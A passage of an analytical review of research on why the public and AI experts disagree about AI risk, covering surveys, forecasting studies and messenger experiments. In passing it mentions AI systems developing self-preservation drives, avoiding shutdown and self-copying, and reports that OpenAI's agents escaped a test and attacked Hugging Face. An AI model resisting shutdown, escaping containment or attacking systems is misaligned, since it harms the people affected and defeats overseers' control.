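Ability may also make people more partisan because it helps them follow politics. *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity*, by Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, used two national surveys with 9,035 American respondents and a vocabulary test as a rough measure of ability. People who scored higher were more hostile to groups on the other side of politics and more favourable to groups on their own, especially if they were liberals. In a separate sample of 3,498 people, cognitive reflection made no difference.

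One explanation they consider is that people have to know which side each group belongs to before they can take sides. A voter who doesn't know that feminists tend to be liberal and Christian fundamentalists conservative won't dislike either group for political reasons. People with higher cognitive ability learn these facts sooner. Reflection may have made no difference because checking one's first answer to a puzzle doesn't teach anyone which groups are allied.

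The same could happen with AI. Someone who follows the news closely is more likely to know about elite cues such as the president's "hoax" remark, and may adopt her side's view from those cues alone, without seeing or misreading any evidence. If so, intelligent people would disagree with one another about AI more than others do simply because they know better what their side thinks.

### How to find out

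These explanations make different predictions about AI, and the last two would be easy to confuse in an ordinary survey.

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Some people lack knowledge | People who know more facts about AI judge its abilities more accurately, whatever their party |
| Some people don't reflect | People who do better on the puzzles judge its abilities more accurately, even among those with equal knowledge |
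| Able people protect their identity | The parties differ more among able people, who also misread new data that embarrass their side |
| Able people know their side's view | The parties differ more among able people, who nevertheless read new data correctly |

The first two predictions apply only where there is a known answer. Researchers can test whether knowledgeable people are more likely to say that vaccines are safe, or that AI can win the International Mathematical Olympiad, because both are true. But nobody knows the chance that AI will cause extinction, so if knowledgeable people gave lower estimates, that wouldn't by itself show that the lower estimates were better. Nuclear power may be the best comparison among the 17 claims, since it too is a technology with a small chance of a terrible accident. In the larger sample, neither party's opinion of nuclear power depended on sophistication.

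The predictions about party also depend on the date. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found partisan differences in trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind even in autumn 2025, when AI was not yet a polarised issue. If the parties had no position on AI then, able people had no party position to defend. By autumn 2026 the parties were 26 points apart on regulation. If either of the last two explanations is right, that gap should be larger, and should have grown faster, among able people.

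Values may also be a better measure of identity than party. *What governs attitudes towards AI* examined 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers, and found that individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology were important drivers of their attitudes to AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, also linked concern about AI to whether people put precaution before unrestricted innovation. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about AI because of values like these. An egalitarian, for example, might oppose AI because it may enrich a few shareholders, without having any facts wrong.

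If knowledge made progressives more worried and conservatives less worried, the two effects could cancel out and produce the near-zero correlation that Travis M. found. As a first check, Clearer Thinking could use its existing data to calculate the correlation separately for each group, although 403 people are too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

A proper study would need about 1,600 people from each party to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the parties' correlations. Researchers would test participants' vocabulary, reflection and knowledge of AI, and ask separately about AI's abilities, its present harms and the chance of extinction. Some participants would then see the skin-cream numbers, while others would see the same numbers presented as counts of companies, with and without strict AI rules, where harmful incidents had fallen or risen. The researchers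 would swap the column headings for half of each group, as Kahan did. They would also ask beforehand whether participants expected such rules to work, to separate party loyalty from ordinary reluctance to believe surprising results.

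## Do experts divide by knowledge or by community?

Experienced computer scientists who study AI disagree enormously about its dangers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it practically zero. One of them may have overlooked an important argument, or each may have settled into a community where his opinion is normal.

### Tools and agents

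To find out the reasons for such disagreements, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI. About one in ten replied, 111 in all. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with seven of the statements, and the average rating in each profession.

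| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
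| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Some of these answers tended to go together. People who expected future AIs to be mere tools also tended to think that others overstate the risks, to believe that we can always turn an AI off, and to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls this the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

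These are clusters of beliefs, though, and not necessarily of people. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and beliefs with a correlation of 0.25 share only about 6% of their variance. Many experts must hold some beliefs from each cluster. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, at least 20% thought both. These views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

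The professions differed least on whether advanced AIs will want to preserve themselves. They differed much more on whether people could turn such a system off and whether existing methods can produce AGI. So their apparent disagreement about danger is partly a disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

The averages for safety researchers are a poor guide to what such researchers believe in general. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and probably only seven of them rated these statements, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey.

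### Who had heard of instrumental convergence

Field also asked the experts how well they knew some technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying in existence, whatever their final goals are. According to the paper's opening summary, only 21% of the experts had heard of it. But in a later table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew more than that.

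Both figures come from the same five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The 63% chose one of the lowest two options, the 21% chose one of the highest two, and the remaining 16% chose "know a little". The summary is therefore wrong, because at least 37% had heard of the term, and more if any of the 63% chose "heard of it".

Experts had gaps in their own field too. Forty-three percent had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, or knew little more than its name, though it is the textbook principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning than the other experts, especially about its harder concepts.

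The least concerned experts tended to know the least about safety concepts, but the relationship is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variance. Experts' views also differed by whether they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

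The handful of safety researchers may account for much of that gap. Suppose 20 people knew the term well enough, including seven safety researchers, and three of the 20 trusted the off switch. The safety researchers' average rating was 1.29, so none of them can have been among those three. The three therefore make up 23% of the other 13 people. Leaving out the safety researchers reduces the gap from 26 points to 18, which could easily be chance with only 13 people on one side.

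### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field thinks scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. This could well be true of some experts. For example, an engineer who has never considered why a machine might resist being turned off has no reason to doubt that the off switch would work.

But people who already fear AI may also join a community and learn its vocabulary there. A student who is frightened by an article about superintelligence and joins a reading group will know what instrumental convergence is within a few weeks. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are more likely than others to believe in it, but few believe in it because they learned the definition.

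Experts can also accept the idea without knowing the term. If 51% expected self-preservation drives and 63% barely knew the name for that prediction, then at least 14% did both. And anyone who attributes the sceptics' views to ignorance of safety research has to let sceptics attribute the safety researchers' views to their weaker grasp of machine learning.

Field's reading task is a better test because it randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why machines might pursue the wrong goals. The others were Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, and, for comparison, a Wired article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but Field found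 no reliable effect of any text.

This is weak evidence for Field's view that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of half a point. A passage that takes under five minutes to read also can't make up for years spent in a different field.

Some of the readers' comments suggest that they had reasons for disagreeing. One objected to predicting AI progress by extending a trend line, because the same method applied to computer chips would eventually give transistors too small to be physically possible. The objection isn't decisive, since a trend can continue long enough to matter before it stops, but the reader had understood the argument and rejected a specific step in it.

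### What 2,778 AI authors said

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a much larger survey in October 2023 and published it in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They offered $50 each to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 15% of those they reached took part.

The researchers told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked how that would turn out in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% gave at least 10%. Each respondent also answered one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the question, 41% to 51% gave at least 10%.

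These numbers are rough. Respondents asked about the chance of extinction or disempowerment because people fail to control AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about the same outcome from AI by any route gave a median of 5%. Failure of control is only one of the routes, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The averages in the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* are inconsistent in the same way, at 19.4% and 16.2%. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but AI researchers evidently don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind.

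Experts' forecasts of progress depend just as much on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect machines to be able to do every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

If knowledge of the danger makes people worry, those who have thought hardest about it should give the highest estimates, and to some extent they did. On the extinction questions, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. A table in the paper also shows 71% of the first group giving more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of the second. But the paper gives both groups a median of 5% on that question, which can't be right if 71% of the first group answered above 10%. Grace and her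 colleagues point out that people may think a lot about a danger because they already fear it, so the difference between 9% and 5% has the same two possible explanations as Field's results.

General expertise made less difference. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among those with at least 1,000 citations and 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field. University and company researchers had the same median on the extinction questions. Geography mattered more, since people who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. Studying in Asia seems unlikely to bring extra knowledge of the danger, so the gap probably reflects culture or social circles, though nobody has shown which.

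Many AI researchers also attribute other people's fears about AI to ignorance. When Grace's team asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Yet most respondents to the survey saw at least a 5% chance that AI would lead to something like human extinction.

### Objections to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some required people to assume that a machine better than humans at everything will exist. This is a fair criticism of the question about long-run outcomes, but the three questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and the answers to them were,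 if anything, more pessimistic.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the survey asked him to guess the chance of extinction without saying how it would happen. Someone can reasonably give a probability without knowing the mechanism, as insurers do for fires, but insurers have past fires to work from, and there are no past extinctions by AI.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper on stochastic parrots, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She complained that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and guessed that busy senior people would be less likely to reply. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as others, but those who did respond gave much the same answers, so the absence of the rest can't have changed the result much. Leaving out the ethics conferences could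 matter more, because people who work on present harms may well have different views about extinction.

Others object that AI Impacts has taken funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. Grace conceded that this criticism is hard to answer without denouncing the movement, but added that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI-caused extinction. The funding is a good reason to look closely at how her team recruited people. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so this was not a sample of campaigners. Still, 85% of those invited never answered, and their opinions could differ from the respondents' in ways that citation counts don't reveal.

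A 2022 survey with a different question and different researchers gives some support. Of the 327 computational linguists surveyed, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They are a minority, but there are far too many of them to be a single clique.

### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how varied their opinions are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they instead ran a survey in the summer of 2024 that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the almost 100,000 researchers they invited, 4,260 responded.

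Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Karanam, who categorized most of the answers by hand, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a somewhat larger group (4%) worried about controlling AI or aligning it with human interests. If nobody belonged to both groups, together they make up about 7%, the same share as worried most about jobs and more than the 4.5% who worried most about bias.

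The 3% is compatible with the median of 5% that Grace's team reported. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation as her greatest worry because she thinks it is certain. The two surveys also agree where their questions are similar. Of the 11 troubling scenarios that Grace's team listed, the spread of false information concerned the most researchers, with 86% considering it a substantial or extreme concern.

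Each side of the public argument can therefore quote a true figure about AI researchers that seems to settle it. Each team also chose the question that suited its interests. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should deal with existing risks instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey can't support that, because people's greatest worries don't show how large the dangers are. Karanam herself says the value of these answers did not lie in their predictive power.

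Researchers' main worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About half (51%) thought it was, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who didn't, 1% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 10% about hype. By contrast, the share who named existential risk was the same in universities and companies. If people in the industry talked about extinction mainly to advertise their products, one might expect company researchers to mention it more often.

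Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So people who expect AI to become very powerful may be more afraid of it or more eager for it.

Researchers were much more optimistic than the public. Asked to weigh benefits against risks, 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. But O'Donovan and his co-authors cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

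Pew Research Center found that women were more concerned than men, both among the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed and among the public. In the London survey, 8% of women and 4% of men worried most about bias. But in Grace's survey, women expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. Ignorance of the technology probably doesn't explain a difference among people who all work on it. More plausibly, women in the field have more experience of biased systems or choose different research topics, but these surveys don't test either idea.

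### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree because some of them don't know the arguments, explaining the arguments should reduce the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues made the most thorough attempt at this in their spring 2023 experiment, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried side's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the unworried side's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The experiment followed up on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and forecasters had also failed to persuade each other.

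The study had 11 people on each side. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, and two were experts. The concerned side was made up of safety researchers and other specialists recommended by people at Open Philanthropy and in effective altruism. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant that humanity either died out or stayed below a million people or a tiny fraction of today's economic output for at least a million years. An AI that took control but left billions of people alive would not count.

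The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. The two sides argued on a private forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The sceptics could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

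Hardly anyone changed their mind because of what the other side said. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason that didn't depend on the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The two groups' estimates still didn't overlap at the end, when the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned was 2.4%.

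By the end of the experiment, the sceptics could summarise the arguments for AI risk well but still weren't persuaded, which counts against ignorance as the main explanation, at least for these people. The organisers chose participants who strongly disagreed, so less committed people might have changed their views more. The experiment also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of community, because the concerned experts came through one network and most of the sceptics through another.

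### What they still disagreed about

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Most had to have an answer by 2030. The best questions still made little difference, partly for a mathematical reason. Take a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 1% chance, and who thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If seeing the sign would raise his estimate to 3.37%, then not seeing it must lower it to 0.41%, because his two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out at his present one:

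0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

Otherwise he should change his estimate now. Small movements are therefore what one should expect from any question whose alarming answer is unlikely.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like this would worry them. The concerned side would be reassured if years passed without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Asking the same 22 people again would be interesting now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test.

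The two sides agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned side 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned side's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force that decides the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

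The two sides disagreed because they started from different places. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard. Their opponents started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and it is hard to say what evidence before 2030 would show which one fits AI better.

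Some people who gave low estimates still took the risk seriously. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying should lead to the same policies. For anyone deciding what to do about AI, the disagreement between someone who says 1% and someone who says 25% may matter less than the disagreement between either of them and someone who won't discuss the subject.

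For both sides, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that relying on peers in this way is mostly sensible, because if people whose judgment you trust have become worried, they have probably learned something. Under Goldman's test, it is sensible only if those peers are less likely to change their minds without good reason than with it. If everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group's view may stay the same even when the evidence changes.

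### The 2026 panel

Experts and superforecasters can also agree that a danger is serious when it is less extreme than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

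The superforecasters were more pessimistic here than the other expert group, which suggests that they don't simply dismiss warnings about AI. The public, though gloomier than researchers about AI in general, was much less likely to expect a disaster of this size. Perhaps experts expect AI to run more of the world's power grids and hospitals, bringing both more benefits and more accidents. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

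The experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, depended heavily on how capable AI becomes. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. Two experts can therefore agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be but give very different estimates of the overall risk if one doubts that AI will progress quickly and the other is sure it will.

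Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because it would leave society less time to adapt. But they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one happened.

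## Do listeners accept or reject claims because of who makes them?

Surveys can't show whether people believe a claim because of who made it, since people hear most arguments from speakers they already trust. A Democrat who worries about AI may be following her party, or she may have heard a senator's reasons and found them convincing. Researchers separate these explanations by giving everyone the same message and randomly choosing which speaker's name each person sees on it.

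*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a study by Hoogeveen and colleagues in which people read obscure statements that sound profound but mean very little. The statements' average credibility rating on a seven-point scale was 4.34 when they were attributed to a scientist and 3.69 when they were attributed to a spiritual leader. Nobody could check the statements, so readers had little besides the source to judge them by. The source may matter less when a message includes reasons.

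### Who counts as an expert

In 2011 Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published an experiment that instead kept the speaker the same and changed what he said. They showed 1,500 American adults the photograph and CV of an invented scientist with a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some people then read an extract in which he warned that climate change was a grave danger, while others read one in which he said the evidence was too weak to justify alarm. Kahan's team did the same with nuclear waste and with laws on carrying handguns.

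When the scientist warned about the climate, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When he played down the danger, 47% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted him as one.

Kahan interprets this as identity-protective cognition, in which people grant expertise to whoever supports their group. But it is also reasonable to think less of an expert who says something you have good grounds to consider false. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that the climate is in danger and 80% sure that a speaker is a real expert, and that real experts get such questions right 90% of the time while fakes get them right half the time. Her confidence in his expertise should rise to 87% if he warns of danger and fall to 59% if he denies it. For a listener who is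 90% sure that there is no danger, these results should be reversed. The two listeners will then disagree about his expertise, even though group loyalty plays no part in their reasoning. The gaps in the experiment were larger than in this example, but the example's numbers are invented, so the difference doesn't show that group loyalty caused the rest.

Even a reasonable listener can discount every expert who disagrees with her and then mistake the remaining experts' agreement for further evidence that she was right. Someone sure that AI is only autocomplete can decide that Geoffrey Hinton has lost his judgment, and someone sure that AI will lead to catastrophe can decide the same about Yann LeCun.

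Kahan's theory also implies that telling people what most scientists believe will drive the two sides further apart, because each side will dismiss the scientists it dislikes. Later experiments on climate change have mostly not found this.

Listeners may have less reason to associate AI scientists with a political side. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found, in a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, that people thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. But opinions of AI scientists were less politicised than those of the other two groups. Much of the data comes from before the gap between the parties on AI widened, so this may have changed.

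### Party over policy

The best-known experiments on party labels are in *Party Over Policy* (2003) by Geoffrey Cohen, a psychologist then at Yale. In the first experiment, students with strong political views read a made-up newspaper report about a welfare proposal. One version of the proposal was more generous than any real American programme, offering a family with one child almost $800 a month plus housing, day care and college tuition. The other was harsher than any real programme, offering $250 a month and few extras. The report said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse. The table shows the students' average support, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

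| Proposal | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported even the harsh proposal if Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported even the generous one if Republicans did. Changing which party backed a proposal shifted the average student's support by more than two points on the seven-point scale. In a second experiment, liberals who saw no party labels preferred the generous proposal (4.75 to 3.31), so they could tell the two apart.

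The students didn't think they had followed their party. When they rated how much different factors had shaped their opinion, they gave the proposal's details 5.71 out of 7 and their own philosophy of government 5.88, but the views of typical Democrats or Republicans only 3.25. They did believe that party influenced other people, especially their opponents. Both camps in the AI debate likewise attribute the other's views to group influence.

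Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result. In a third experiment, students who saw party labels remembered as many details of the proposals as those who didn't, and said they had read just as carefully. In a fourth, Cohen described a job training programme to 49 liberal students and told some of them that Democrats opposed it. Of the students who weren't told this, 76% wrote an editorial in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who were told wrote one against it. The label also changed what students thought the programme was. Those told of the opposition were more likely to mention menial work or low pay, and less likely to mention good training.

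These effects are very large, but the samples were small and unusual. The first experiment had 72 usable participants, about nine for each number in the table, and Cohen had picked them for their strong partisanship. The reports in the first two experiments also quoted politicians from both parties, so some students may have responded to the politicians' arguments. Cohen checked this with 29 more liberals, who saw only the percentages. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous proposal still lowered their support, from 5.20 to 4.07.

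Following a party can be as sensible as following trusted peers, since its politicians may know about a flaw that the newspaper didn't mention. It is harder to defend the liberals who read that the plan would give a family $250 a month and liked it because Democrats did.

In later studies, a policy's content had more influence. In a survey experiment with 4,019 American adults about sending troops to South Korea, switching both parties from opposition to support raised public support by 12 to 22 percentage points. Changing the reasons for going and the likely casualties moved it by 5 to 12 points. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested whether people rely on party labels because they lack information or because they don't think hard enough. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information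 about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, while encouragement to think harder had no measurable effect. The result for thinking harder fits Cohen's study, in which reading with more effort didn't stop students from following the party label. The result for information does not, because Cohen's students had the policy details and followed the label anyway. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cohen chose such committed partisans.

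Cohen expected party labels to matter most when an issue is ambiguous and people haven't yet decided how it relates to their values. Labels should matter less for abortion, because almost everyone knows where each party stands. AI fit Cohen's description very well until recently, which makes it more plausible that party leaders contributed to the reversal in the polls.

### The same test on AI

Only a few experiments have varied who makes a claim about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text from a scientist or a journalist. The text said either that AI saves energy or that it uses a great deal of it. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how much each text changed the ratings, compared with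 reading no text.

| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the text mattered a lot and the messenger hardly at all. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance.

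But the journalist in this experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists' authority. Neither speaker belonged to a party, sold AI or campaigned against it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a Republican would take a warning from Bernie Sanders, or how a reader of left-wing magazines would take one from Sam Altman.

People may find a speaker less persuasive if they regard the speaker as hostile. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to correct the mistaken beliefs of 2,144 people. It was 28% less persuasive when the researchers had told people that it was biased against their party, though it kept most of its effect. The beliefs were not about AI, so the experiment only suggests how people would respond to claims about AI from a speaker they regard as hostile.

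In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 people read a short argument for a policy. The argument was attributed to a human expert, an AI or no one, and the AI label did not make it less persuasive. A language model wrote all the arguments, with instructions to cite two expert sources and quote a third expert. Readers who distrusted the supposed author could still trust the experts in the text, so this was a weak test of whether authority matters.

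Other studies of AI messages can't isolate the speaker's effect. Field's experiment with AI experts changed the author and the text together. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, deliberately removed the speaker. In late 2024 they showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy political statements about AI and automation, which were fictitious so that nobody would take them for a real politician's speech. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view of the technology. We wouldn't expect this if people simply rejected unwelcome arguments, though those who already agreed with a statement had less room to shift further towards it. A real party's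 name on the statement might have changed the result.

### Executives and an escaped AI

The most suggestive evidence about well-known speakers comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of discussions with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

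In the second round, the script replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, warnings that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible.

Nobody can tell how much the executives' names contributed to conservatives' rejection of the warning, because the second script changed several things at once and the scripts were tested in focus groups instead of on a large random sample. The Hugging Face attack is something that happened, while a warning from Musk is only an opinion, so sceptics of any party should find the attack more convincing. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and left out a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received.

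The experiment in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) is better suited to this question. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about a risk from AI, attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator. The release contains the raw data but no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it was fairly large, about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

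No published experiment appears to have given Americans the same warning about an AI catastrophe while varying whether it came from a company leader, an activist, an independent scientist, a Republican politician or a Democratic politician. This is a serious gap because much of the public argument assumes that the speaker's effect is obvious. The experiment would not be hard to run. About 400 people per speaker could detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two speakers, although showing that Republicans and Democrats respond differently would take several times as many.

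### The reasons people gave

Researchers can also ask people why they reject a claim. The research organisation Rethink Priorities did this with the 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of 1,101 Americans recruited online, 342 disagreed with the statement. The researchers sorted the written explanations of those who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

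| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of these themes is about the people who signed the statement. Among the comments that Rethink Priorities quotes, the closest to an attack on them is "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which is an example of Bulverism. It comes from the science fiction theme, which covers about ten people. About 123 people objected to what the statement says, on the grounds that other problems matter more.

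Many of these objections were about timing or priorities, and some people who made them thought AI needed careful regulation. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, so a respondent could reject it because nuclear war seemed worse and still want action on AI. One person thought AI couldn't be close to dangerous because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, took dictation badly. Siri was a poor guide to AI's abilities even in 2023, but the objection rested on a reason the person could drop after seeing a better system.

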